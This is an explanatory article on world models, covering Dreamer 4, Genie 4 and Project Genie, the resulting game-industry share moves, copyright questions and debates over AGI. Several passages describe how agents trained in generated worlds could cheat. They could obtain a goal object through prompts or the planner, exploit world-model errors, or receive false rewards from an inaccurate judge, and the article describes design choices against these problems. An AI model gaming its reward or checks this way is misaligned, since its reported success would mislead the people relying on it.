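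An earlier version of Dreamer had already learned to find diamonds by playing Minecraft itself. All the agents trained for *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found them within 100 million steps. That much trial and error is fine in a game but unattractive for a robot, which could break things as it learns. Dreamer 4 had only a fixed collection of 2,541 hours of recorded human play, which included the players' actions and notes of events such as picking up an item.

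The training had three stages. First, a network with two billion parameters learned to predict the next frames from past frames and actions. Then the team added outputs that imitate the human players and predict rewards. In the last stage, which Hafner and colleagues call "imagination training", the agent practised inside the model, starting from moments in the recordings, and learned from the predicted rewards.

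These imagined sequences are much shorter than the search for a diamond, so the agent also learns to estimate the rewards that would follow after a sequence ends. In simplified form, it tries to increase

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 0.997$$

At 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away is 1,200 steps away and counts for only $0.997^{1200} \approx 2.7\%$ of an immediate one. A diamond 20 minutes away would count for practically nothing. The team therefore divided the job into smaller tasks, each with its own reward, and gave them to the agent one after another.

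Several design choices make cheating harder. The agent is penalized for straying too far from the behaviour it learned from people, which should also keep it in situations similar to those the model was trained on. The part of the network that predicts the world has no access to the current task, so it can't produce a diamond just because the task is to find one. The team also trained that part on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra examples of success used to train the agent, because those might have made it predict success too often.

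The team tested the finished agent in the real game over 1,000 hour-long attempts, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven attempts. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 language model and trained only to imitate the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts. OpenAI's earlier agent rarely got beyond making sticks, even though it was trained on about 100 times as much data as Hafner and colleagues used.

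Dreamer 4 is good evidence that skills learned in imagination can transfer to the real game, although it rarely obtains a diamond. The iron pickaxe is a more useful measure because the agent succeeds in 29% of 1,000 attempts, which is enough to compare agents reliably.

The quality of the world model probably mattered a lot. A person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. In the larger version of Oasis, the Minecraft imitation from 2024, the number was five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add whole structures the player hadn't built, so an agent trained there might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to make a house.

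Hafner and colleagues couldn't run the same comparison with Genie 3 because it offered only camera movement and one general "interact" button. They also argue that models like Genie 3 still represent objects too imprecisely, and often need too many chips, to be practical for training agents. Dreamer 4's model runs in real time on a single chip, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and it can't generate scenes such as a sweet shop.

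The approach could eventually extend to worlds with few recordings of the controls. The team trained a version of the model on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours of footage. By one measure of picture accuracy, this version gained 85% of the benefit of having all the actions.

### Robots that practise in video

Some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from robots. World-Gymnast, released in February, trains a robot policy inside a video model that takes the robot's movements as input, while a vision-language model scores the attempts. On a real robot arm, the policy succeeded up to 18 times as often as one trained only on demonstrations, and up to twice as often as one trained in a conventional simulator.

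The factor of 18 is less impressive than it sounds, because the weaker policy must have succeeded in at most 5.6% of attempts for the better one to stay within 100%. The comparison with the conventional simulator is more informative, because both policies had practised. It suggests that a model trained on real video can already be the better training environment for some tasks, despite its trouble with contact and small objects.

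### What Genie 4 offers an agent

Neither Google's model page nor news coverage of the launch mentions an agent trained in Genie 4. Google DeepMind lists SIMA under "Future applications". The experiment with the checkers-playing robot involved planning, and there is no sign that a policy learned from it.

More realistic worlds would be useful for training an agent to work outside them, as long as objects also respond realistically when touched. The agent could learn from sound to turn around when a car approaches from behind. SIMA 2, as published, receives only images and text, so it would need an audio input to learn this way.

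Live prompts may be the most useful addition for training. Engadget reported in 2025 that Google saw them as a way to train agents in Genie 3, and Genie 4 can combine them with Gemini's planning. Once an agent reliably finds the lollipop, the task setter could turn off the lights or fill the shop with customers. The agent should have no access to the prompts, because it could use one to put the lollipop in its hand without searching for it.

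Gemini's planning creates a similar risk. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* noted that Genie 3 had no information about SIMA's goal. If Genie 4's planner had that information, it might make the shopkeeper hand over a lollipop. Dreamer 4's rule of hiding the task from the world model would be worth copying.

Genie 4 has no built-in way to tell whether the agent has succeeded. A game engine can check whether an item is in the player's inventory, but Genie 4 outputs only pictures and sound. In commercial games, the SIMA team often detected success by using software to read on-screen messages. That would be unreliable in Genie 4, which has trouble rendering text, so a judge has to decide from the video whether the agent succeeded.

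A fairly accurate judge can still mislead an agent that rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent finds the lollipop in 5 of 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes but also 10% of the failures. On average, it will reward 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to failed attempts. That share falls as the agent improves, but the mistaken rewards may keep it from improving.

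Generated worlds also simulate other people poorly, so an agent that practises in a crowded shop could learn that customers drift aside or disappear when it walks into them.

Around a minute of continuous interaction is enough time for an agent to look for a lollipop, but too short for a longer task such as finding a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer 4 learns from short imagined sequences, which suggests that a developer could work around the limit by starting each session from a picture of a half-finished task. However, the picture wouldn't show what the agent was carrying, and Genie 4 would have to generate the rest of the world again each time.

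Cost is a bigger obstacle for outside developers. At $363 an hour, a Genie 4 session costs about 0.42 cents per frame. If an agent took one step per frame, the 100 million steps in which the earlier Dreamer found diamonds would cost $420,000. Even developers in the highest tier can make only 1,000 requests a day, which allows about 17 hours of practice if each request starts a session of around a minute. At that rate, the 100 million steps would take about ten weeks, or half as long if every session ran to the API's two-minute cut-off. Google can avoid the API's price and request limit by running Genie 4 on its own computers, as it presumably did with Genie 3 for SIMA 2.

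## Project Genie and the video game business

On 29 January 2026, Google opened Project Genie to its top-tier subscribers in the United States. They could move through silent worlds that Genie 3 generated around them, for up to a minute at a time. *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* (Bellan, 2026) described the release as part of an effort to collect feedback and training data. The day after the release, investors sold shares in companies that make games or the software behind them.

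By that afternoon, shares in Unity, which sells one of the two leading game engines, had fallen 21%, as Kachwala (2026) reported in *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*. Roblox, whose users build games for one another, had fallen more than 12%, and Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, 10%. The Polish studio CD Projekt was down almost 9%, according to Insider Gaming's *Gaming Stocks Fall Drastically After Google Project Genie Announcement*. Epic Games, which makes the other leading engine, Unreal, is privately held and so has no public share price.

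Unity traded as low as $27.80 that day, after closing at $38.40 the day before. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* reports this as a 35% drop, but it was about 28%.

Kachwala notes that some big-budget games take five to seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and that Project Genie might shorten the work. If it did, established studios would face many more competitors, and engine makers might lose customers.

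Several analysts thought the market had overreacted. According to Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026), Piotr Poniatowski of mBank called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator" because players couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot. Andrew Marok of Raymond James, who upgraded Take-Two, argued that investors had jumped from "world models can generate environments" to "engines are obsolete", skipping the hard part of shipping a game that behaves predictably for a huge audience.

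Some people in the industry were blunter. Andrew Green, the chief executive of Storygrounds, said investors' reaction "tells you everything about how little Wall Street understands games", as quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*. The consultant Eric Kress questioned Google's record in games. Google had shut down Stadia, its game-streaming service, three years earlier.

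Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the games business at New York University, told Reuters to expect "a real transformation" once AI produces experiences of its own instead of speeding up existing work. But he told Sherwood News that it was naive to see today's tools as a threat, because lasting value comes from engines, live operations and player communities that take years to build.

### The shares since January

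The selling continued for weeks, though Project Genie wasn't the only reason. Sherwood News places it in a series of sell-offs that new AI products set off in the industries they seemed to threaten, including trucking. High memory chip prices were also hurting hardware makers.

The table's January closing figures come from Peters, *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*, and Video Games Chronicle's figure for Unity. The October prices come from Moadel (2026), *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders*. Three of the January prices are calculated from the percentage falls.

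| | 29 January, close | 30 January, close | 7 October, morning | Change since 29 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unity** | $38.40 | $29.10 | $46.57 | +21% |
| **Roblox** | $75.73 | $65.76 | $43.87 | −42% |
| **Take-Two** | $239.27 | $220.30 | $201.90 | −16% |

Unity's shares fell furthest in January, but by October Unity was the only one of the three above its old price. That recovery is weak evidence against the theory that world models are about to replace game engines, because investors may have been responding to Unity's advertising business. The company's advertising revenue grew 35% in the second quarter of 2026, while revenue from the division that sells its creation tools grew 2%.

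Unity also rose 4% on 7 October, when it announced a partnership with Google on tools for making games from text. Roblox fell 4% the same morning. Moadel attributes the difference to the market for user-built games, the core of Roblox's business.

Genie 4 doesn't seem to have caused another sell-off. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *谷歌Genie 4来了* (2026), repeated a joke that game studios were holding a long meeting that day, but reported no fall in shares. The effect of the November releases is harder to judge, because *Grand Theft Auto VI* was due out on 19 November, the day Google opened Genie 4 to developers, and could also have moved Take-Two's shares.

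### A ski run with coins

Google DeepMind lists film-making, interactive learning, spatial design, "playful exploration" and agent training as future uses of Genie 4, but not video games. The demonstration closest to a video game is a first-person ski run, with gates on the course and coin-like targets hanging ahead of the skier.

To sell this as a game, a developer would first need a way to save progress, so that a player with 30 coins still has them tomorrow. A game engine writes the number to a file. The first *Pokémon* games kept a player's whole adventure in 32 kilobytes of memory on the cartridge. Genie 4 can't reopen a finished session. A player could start a new one from the last picture, which before compression is 84 times as large as the *Pokémon* memory, but it wouldn't show which gates the skier had missed or what lay further down the slope.

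The rules also have to hold every time. A coin should vanish when the skier touches it and add one to the total. If Genie 4 got this right 99% of the time, the chance of a faultless run past 200 coins would be

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%.$$

Games built in engines also have bugs, but a developer can correct the faulty line of code, whereas with Genie 4 the developer can reword the description and hope that the error becomes rarer.

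An ordinary program could keep the score outside the model, just as it could store the position in a game of checkers. The program would still have to recognise from the video that the skier had touched a coin, and it couldn't stop Genie 4 from drawing the same coin again.

A race needs the same course for everyone. Genie 4 generates the lower gates during each run, so two players would ski different slopes and their times wouldn't be a fair comparison. Reusing the same random numbers might make a run repeatable if the player pressed exactly the same keys at the same moments. But if a second player turned slightly earlier, the model would continue from a different history, and the next gate could be somewhere else. Testers would have a similar problem reproducing a fault.

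Genie 4 also takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press on a fast connection, and typing an instruction such as "dodge" would take longer. At 90 km/h, the skier travels another 5 to 12.5 metres before turning, compared with 2.5 metres in a console game that responds in a tenth of a second. Players could learn to turn early for a gate they can see, but they couldn't do much about a fallen skier who comes into view 15 metres ahead, because they also need about a quarter of a second to react.

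Players can't yet race against friends, because Google lists shared environments as an unsolved problem. The published quotas would also limit a single-player skiing game. A developer in the highest tier can run ten sessions at once, so an eleventh customer would have to wait.

### What an hour of play costs

A finished game runs on the player's own machine, and the player pays for the electricity, which is a few cents an hour for a console that draws 200 watts. With Genie 4, Google's computers generate every frame for every player. The developer pays about $363 an hour at API prices, so the full price of a $70 game would cover about 11 and a half minutes of play.

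That comparison leaves out the cost of making the game, which is where a world model could save money. If a game costs $D$ to develop, and $N$ people each play it for $h$ hours, the developer's cost per hour of play is

$$\frac{D}{N h} + r,$$

where $r$ is the cost of running it for an hour. Take a blockbuster that costs $300 million and has ten million players, who spend 20 hours each on it. Development comes to $1.50 an hour, and for a single-player game $r$ is close to zero. Even if Genie 4 reduced the development cost to nothing, its running cost would have to fall by a factor of about 240 to compete.

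Such a fall is possible, and would take about eight years if the price halved every year, or less than two and a half if it dropped tenfold every year. The API price may also be well above Google's own cost. But capacity matters too. In January, each Project Genie session used a dedicated chip, according to Particle News' *Google launches Project Genie*. At that rate, a game with 100,000 people playing at once would need 100,000 chips.

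By the same formula, Genie 4 costs less when hardly anybody plays. If a rough prototype would cost $5,000 to build in a game engine, Genie 4 is cheaper as long as people spend less than about 14 hours in it in total. A team can find out in a few minutes whether a ski run through stained-glass mountains looks good.

### Prototypes and film storyboards

Early testers have mostly used Genie 4 for prototyping. 第一财经 reports that, according to Google's feedback from these testers, game developers turn first ideas into explorable prototypes and try out visual styles, materials and interactions before writing any engine code. The article doesn't name any studios or resulting games. Google chose the testers and passed on their comments, so less satisfied testers may be missing.

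A Genie 4 prototype is more useful for judging how a game looks and feels than how difficult it is. The team making the skiing game could judge the light, the snow spray and the feeling of speed. It couldn't tell whether the course was too difficult, because that depends on exact distances and response times, which would change once someone rebuilt the game in an engine.

The rebuilding takes a lot of work because Genie 4 outputs video, while an engine needs the mountain as a shape with surfaces the skis can touch. 第一财经 reports that some in the industry think studios can import world models' output into engines as raw material. With Genie 4, studios would first have to reconstruct 3D objects from the video, and any drift in the picture would make the reconstruction less accurate.

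Project Genie also has features for people who just want to play around, such as its agent and public gallery. Since January, users have been able to change existing worlds, a feature called World Remixing in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers*. Because Genie 4 can't restore an old session, a visitor who opens someone else's world presumably gets a new one made from the same description or picture.

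Film-makers need less permanence, because a storyboard, the series of sketches that plans a scene, only has to settle what happens and where the camera goes. One of Google's demonstrations follows an extravagantly dressed man through the backstage corridors of a theatre, past performers putting on make-up or hurrying to the stage. To plan such a shot, a director would normally ask an artist to draw it or someone to build a rough corridor in 3D software. With Genie 4, the director could follow the man down the corridor, type that the lights fail, and then try the scene again with the camera in front of him. Ten one-minute takes would cost about $60.

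Google's testers worked much like this, according to 第一财经. Even before Genie 4, film-makers wanted to use Genie to try out new environments, Shlomi Fruchter said in an interview published by Google.

The takes won't match, though. They can all begin with the same reference image, but Genie 4 makes up whatever is round the first bend each time. If the director likes the staircase in the fourth take and the mirrors in the seventh, somebody has to combine them by hand. The mismatch is fine for a plan, since a crew will build or find the real corridor later, but it means the takes can't be cut together into a finished scene.

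The fixed 16:9 picture is a smaller problem. Google works around it in its motorcycle prompt by requesting solid black bars. In the wider 2.39:1 format common in cinemas, the bars would leave about 536 of the 720 lines for the picture.

### Engine makers and developers

Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, told investors in February that world models would be "a source of inspiration and assets" and wouldn't replace game engines. Zhang Junbo (张俊波), who runs Unity's Chinese business, spoke to 第一财经 before Genie 4 came out. Zhang doubts that a single sentence will ever produce a proper game, and expects the engine to become the control desk that connects AI models, artwork, code and publishing. Both executives sell an engine, so one would expect them to argue this, but the missing save file and the changing ski course support their view that world models won't replace engines, at least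 for now.

Google's own plans support this. Three weeks before it announced Genie 4, it joined Unity in presenting a separate way to make games with AI. Google's experimental Playground lets adults make games from written descriptions. Moadel reports that these games will have leaderboards and matchmaking, which are of little use without fixed rules. A more advanced version, Unity Spark, will run on Unity's engine. In *Google Playground and Unity Spark will enable creators to easily generate 3D*, Takahashi (2026) quotes Bromberg as stressing that it "isn't about 'one-shotting'", or getting a whole game from one prompt. Users will build with items from Unity's store, many of them made by human artists.

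Roblox has chosen to generate objects that work. In February, it opened a test version of its "4D" tool, which can make a drivable car with turning wheels. Because the car exists as an object in Roblox's engine, every player on the server can see it in the same place.

Other companies also sell or give away world models. Marble, which the start-up World Labs released in November 2025, lets users export a generated place as 3D data, so it fits Bromberg's description of a source of assets better than Genie 4 does, though its places are mostly static. LingBot-World, from a robotics company in China's Ant Group, is closer to Genie because it generates video in response to the user's controls. Its makers published the weights in January 2026, so a studio with enough hardware can run it without paying Google by the second.

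Developers are much more hostile to generative AI than the executives are. In the 2026 Game Developers Conference (GDC) survey of about 2,300 people in the industry, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier, and only 7% thought it was having a positive one. About 36% used generative AI tools in their work. Of those users, 35% made prototypes with them, and only 5% used them for features that players would encounter.

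Those answers predate Project Genie's opening and concern generative AI in general, so they don't measure opinion on world models. They suggest, though, that a tool for prototypes would meet less resistance than one that generates the finished game. By contrast, Kachwala cites a Google study in which nearly 90% of developers used AI agents. Google sells AI tools, and the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

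Players can be hostile too. In December 2025, the publisher Running With Scissors dropped a planned game after complaints about AI-generated graphics in its trailer, Sherwood News reports. The same month, the Indie Game Awards withdrew a prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because it launched with some AI-generated textures. A game in which AI generates every frame would probably face strong resistance.

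### Link with a paraglider

On the day Project Genie opened, Jay Peters of The Verge used it to make several worlds in the style of Nintendo games. One featured Link, the hero of the *Zelda* series, with a paraglider.

Google had tried to prevent this by giving Project Genie guardrails against recognisable copyrighted material, according to Particle News' *Google DeepMind rolls out Project Genie*. The article also mentions a cease-and-desist letter from Disney to Google. Disney sent it in December 2025, before the public could use Project Genie, and it concerned Google's AI models in general.

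The guardrails were uneven. Peters could generate Link, but Bellan couldn't generate mermaids in an underwater kingdom or an ice queen in a castle. Disney has films about both, but Hans Christian Andersen's nineteenth-century stories about a mermaid and a snow queen are in the public domain. By the time Peters's article appeared, Google had begun to refuse requests for a world based on *Super Mario 64*.

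Blocking the name "Link" is easy, but a user can upload a picture of him or describe him without naming him. Live prompts make the character even harder to block, because a user might start with a boy in a meadow, then add a green tunic, pointed ears and a blue shield one at a time. Nintendo doesn't own any of these features, but the result might look very much like its character Link.

In the United States, copyright protects a character's appearance and a game's artwork, but not the idea of gliding across a valley. Copying the look of even a simple game can infringe copyright. In 2012, a federal court ruled against Xio, a company whose puzzle game imitated the pieces and playing field of *Tetris*.

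Google DeepMind's model page for Genie 4 mentions neither protected characters nor licences from game publishers. Any dispute over training on game footage would be separate from disputes over what users generate.

Studios also have to consider whether they would own a world that Genie 4 generated. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to count as the author of the result. A studio that sold the generated ski run unchanged might therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. If its artists used the run only as a sketch and built the final version themselves, the studio could claim copyright in what they made.

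## Are world models a step towards AGI?

On its model page, Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Google DeepMind's stated reason is that training and testing agents in more lifelike worlds brings them closer to working in the physical world.

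Google doesn't spell the argument out, but it seems to need three premises:

1. An agent that can handle many kinds of task needs a model of the world.
2. To learn one, it needs more experience than the real world can supply.
3. Generated worlds can supply that experience.

The argument uses "world model" in two senses. In the first premise, it means something inside the agent, like a person's expectation that a cup pushed off a table will fall. In the third, it means a separate system in which the agent practises. Researchers use the term for both. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among its meanings, and says that even a policy can contain an implicit model. So evidence that agents need an inner model doesn't yet show that they need a separate one like Genie.

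### A theorem about capable agents

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can just react to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can't work for agents that reliably reach long, varied goals, because anyone who gives such an agent goals and watches its choices can work out a model of its environment.

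Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70% of pushes and then closes itself. An examiner asks the robot to press a red or blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most 60 times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue. As the examiner raises the threshold, the robot keeps pressing blue up to 69 but switches to red at 70, because "at most 70" has become slightly more likely than "more than 70". The examiner can infer the probability of about 70% from this switch without looking inside the robot's network.

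Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a table of what leads to what, which is all that the theorem means by a world model. If $P$ is the true probability of some result and $\hat P$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row, and $\delta$ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate could be off by 22 percentage points at 11 sub-goals, 7 points at 101 and 2 points at 1,001.

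Rare events are an exception. If an event happens 1% of the time, an agent that manages 101 sub-goals could still be wrong about the event's probability by 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the event as impossible. An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no world model, because it can choose the best action without estimating how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

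The proof assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment with fixed rules, and that every state can be reached from every other, so every change can be undone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random, though random choices make the estimate less precise. Neither proof covers environments with irreversible changes, such as a plate smashing.

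Within those limits the first premise looks sound, but it isn't enough to support Google's case. The states in the table could be as simple as "door open" and "door shut", and the theorem doesn't require a picture of the door. The theorem also shows only that general agents have world models. It doesn't show that a good world model helps anyone to build a general agent.

### Predicting without pictures

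Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked on the rival approach at Meta, agrees that agents need world models but thinks the models should not predict pixels. According to the summary of his position in *VJEPA* (2026), agents should learn to predict at several levels of detail and over several timescales, and plan without reconstructing what the camera sees.

Think of a robot that has to fetch a ball from a lawn. A video generator has to draw every blade of grass, although nobody could predict where each one will be and the robot doesn't need to know. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The two methods reduce different errors in training:

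$$\text{pixels: } \|\hat x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}\| \qquad\quad \text{JEPA: } \|P(E(x_t),\, a_t) - E(x_{t+1})\|$$

The encoder $E$ turns a frame into a set of numbers, called a representation, and the predictor $P$ predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. Training doesn't require $E$ to preserve the grass, so $E$ can leave it out. But if $E$ gave the same numbers for every frame, the predictions would be perfectly accurate and useless, so JEPA developers need ways to prevent this collapse, such as comparing the prediction with the output of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

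In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied this method to more than a million hours of internet video, training the network to fill in the representations of hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, which included failed attempts and had no labels showing what the task was or whether it succeeded.

The team gives the model a photograph of the desired result. The model samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation after each, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the photograph. After ten rounds of refinement, the arm makes one movement and the search starts again. The team compared this with the same kind of search using Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they had also trained on the robot videos. The robot was in a lab that didn't appear in the training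 data.

| | Cosmos (generates video) | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach a position** | 80% | 100% |
| **Grasp a cup** | 0% | 60% |
| **Grasp a box** | 20% | 20% |
| **Pick up and place a cup** | 0% | 80% |
| **Pick up and place a box** | 0% | 50% |
| **Planning time per movement** | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes this as a 15-fold speed advantage. That understates the difference, because V-JEPA 2 also tried ten times as many candidates, so each one took about a 150th as long. Genie 4 is far faster than Cosmos was, but using it for this kind of search would still be expensive. Simulating 8,000 quarter-second futures for each movement of the arm would produce 2,000 seconds of video and cost about $200 at API prices.

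The success rates are weaker evidence than the speed. Each is based on only ten runs, Meta's own team did the comparison, and as far as they knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for V-JEPA 2, and they gave it photographs of the intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks. Its predictions get worse the further ahead they go, so drift isn't limited to systems that generate images.

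This year's successors work on those weaknesses. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen encoder but trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations, and studies how it improves with size and data. It warns against a direct comparison with V-JEPA 2 because the training data differ so much. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds robot control on the same kind of predictive representations. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that searching through actions at every step is slow; even V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds per action. An ordinary JEPA predictor gives a single answer, so if a ball might roll either way, it may predict something in between, much as a model that predicts images produces a blur. *VJEPA* predicts a range of representations instead, though *From Generation to Simulation* notes that its tests so far are theoretical or on toy problems. In January, *Value-guided action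 planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the planning results of such models promising but still limited.

Researchers who generate video have a good reply to the objection that it takes too much computing time. *V-JEPA Policy* describes a family of "world-action models", in which developers adapt a trained video generator to control a robot. In one of these, FastWAM, learning to predict future video improved the robot's policy even when the developers switched off the prediction during use. Video prediction can therefore help in training without making the robot wait four minutes before it moves.

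Their other reply is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The grass, for example, becomes relevant if someone asks the robot to mow it. Assran and colleagues accept that what V-JEPA 2 can do depends on what its representation retains. Any agent with a camera can also use a generated picture, and a person can check it for mistakes, whereas V-JEPA 2's predictions are numbers that only suit a system built around its encoder. Abstract prediction has the better evidence for planning a known robot's next movement, but a practice world that many different agents can enter needs generated pictures.

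### Where the experience comes from

The second premise is most convincing for robots. Genie researchers Jack Parker-Holder and Diego Rivas told heise online that robots need realistic simulation because they will have to operate in the real world, and that simulation could spare them millions of failed attempts. Parker-Holder said world models were about where language models had been in 2021.

V-JEPA 2 complicates this a little, because it learned simple tasks from less than three days of robot video, though only after training on a million hours (114 years) of other video. General video is plentiful, but records of what happens when a particular robot acts are scarce, and a simulator could add to them.

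Language and coding agents have meanwhile advanced without training in generated worlds. In October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

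These results are consistent with the idea that agents need a great deal of practice, because mathematics and programming already have excellent practice grounds. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and programmers can run tests on code. These checks are exact, take little compute and don't drift. Generated video is one of several sources of experience, and it matters most for tasks that involve a body or a place.

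Some people at Google suggest that AGI may instead arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*). That route doesn't obviously depend on simulators either.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chairman, doubts that text and code are enough. At the Cannes advertising festival in June, he said that intelligence has to understand the physical world, according to AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* (2026). He also compared human imagination to a physics simulator, drawing on his research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made a similar argument that month, according to Liang's *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (2026).

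Yet much of what Hassabis thinks AI still lacks has little to do with pictures. In 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he says that AI has to ask its own questions, and that agents need to retain and consolidate memories, which a longer input window won't achieve. Genie 4 worlds last around a minute and can't be reopened, so they give agents little chance to practise long-term memory.

In his latest interview, with the *Wall Street Journal* in October, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, down from three to five earlier in the year (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). He dismisses high scores on standard tests as narrow optimisation. In February he proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and seeing whether it could arrive at Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity. The autumn's mathematical results don't settle whether AI could do this, since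 people had posed both problems and Alpöge guided the work on the proof until close to the end. But they make it harder to argue that language-based systems are about to stall because they lack a physical world.

### The sceptics and the orbiting planets

The third premise faces the most direct criticism. In *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, a TechRadar opinion piece from 31 October, Eric Hal Schwartz admires Genie 4 but complains that Google can't announce an achievement without bringing in AGI. He accepts that there is science behind the claim, but objects that a convincing fake world doesn't show that the AI understands the real one.

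Popular AI distinguishes plausible physics from accurate physics. A watermelon that bursts believably in one clip may not obey the same physical rules in the next hundred. Viewers noticed that a castle tower in Google's own footage changed from square to round within about eleven seconds.

An "unlimited" supply of environments can also repeat the same error. If Genie 4 simulates burning oil incorrectly, every kitchen it generates will share the mistake. Skills learned in a world model can still transfer, as Dreamer 4 showed in Minecraft, provided that the model is accurate about what those skills depend on.

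A network's predictions may not reveal whether it is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. It did so almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law says that the force depends on both masses and on the distance $r$:

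$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

For one sample of solar systems, the search returned

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)),$$

which doesn't include the distance at all. Other samples gave other formulas, each as strange as the last. A control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The team found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently kept just enough information to continue the game. A video model might likewise keep just enough to generate the next frame.

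*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came from the design of Vafa and colleagues' experiment. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the past positions during training, a technique that also kept GameNGen's picture sharp. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces, because it could no longer extend a long curve and had to base its predictions on what was happening at that moment.

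That is good evidence that prediction can lead to the right laws. It is weaker evidence about Genie 4, because the researchers knew which laws they were looking for when they chose the restrictions. A short memory would also suit Genie 4 poorly, because its users expect the clock tower to still be there when they turn round.

A more practical reply is that an agent may not need the laws. People caught balls long before Newton, and Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets very well. For a robot that does the same job every day, a collection of rules of thumb could be enough. Such a collection is a worse foundation for general intelligence, which has to handle changing tasks. In the Othello experiments, the networks whose inner models were closer to the real board also did better on new tasks involving the board.

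### What "understanding" means

Richens and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues define "world model" differently, so their findings need not conflict. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is anything that gives roughly correct probabilities for what happens next. The orbit network does this very well, if we ignore that no agent controls the planets. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has a world model only if it applies the same underlying picture, such as masses and distances, to new tasks. The orbit network fails that test, and further experiments on the planets would not settle which definition is right.

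Much of the dispute over whether Genie 4 "understands" the world is of this kind. If understanding means predicting what a scene will look like next, Genie 4 has some, with gaps that the physics benchmarks can measure. If it means having consistent laws that hold in unfamiliar situations, researchers could test for it, but they would need more access than Google gives them. As Popular AI points out, errors like the changing tower show that the system is unreliable but don't prove that it has no inner representation of space. If understanding means a conscious grasp of what rain is, none of the experiments described here provides evidence either way.

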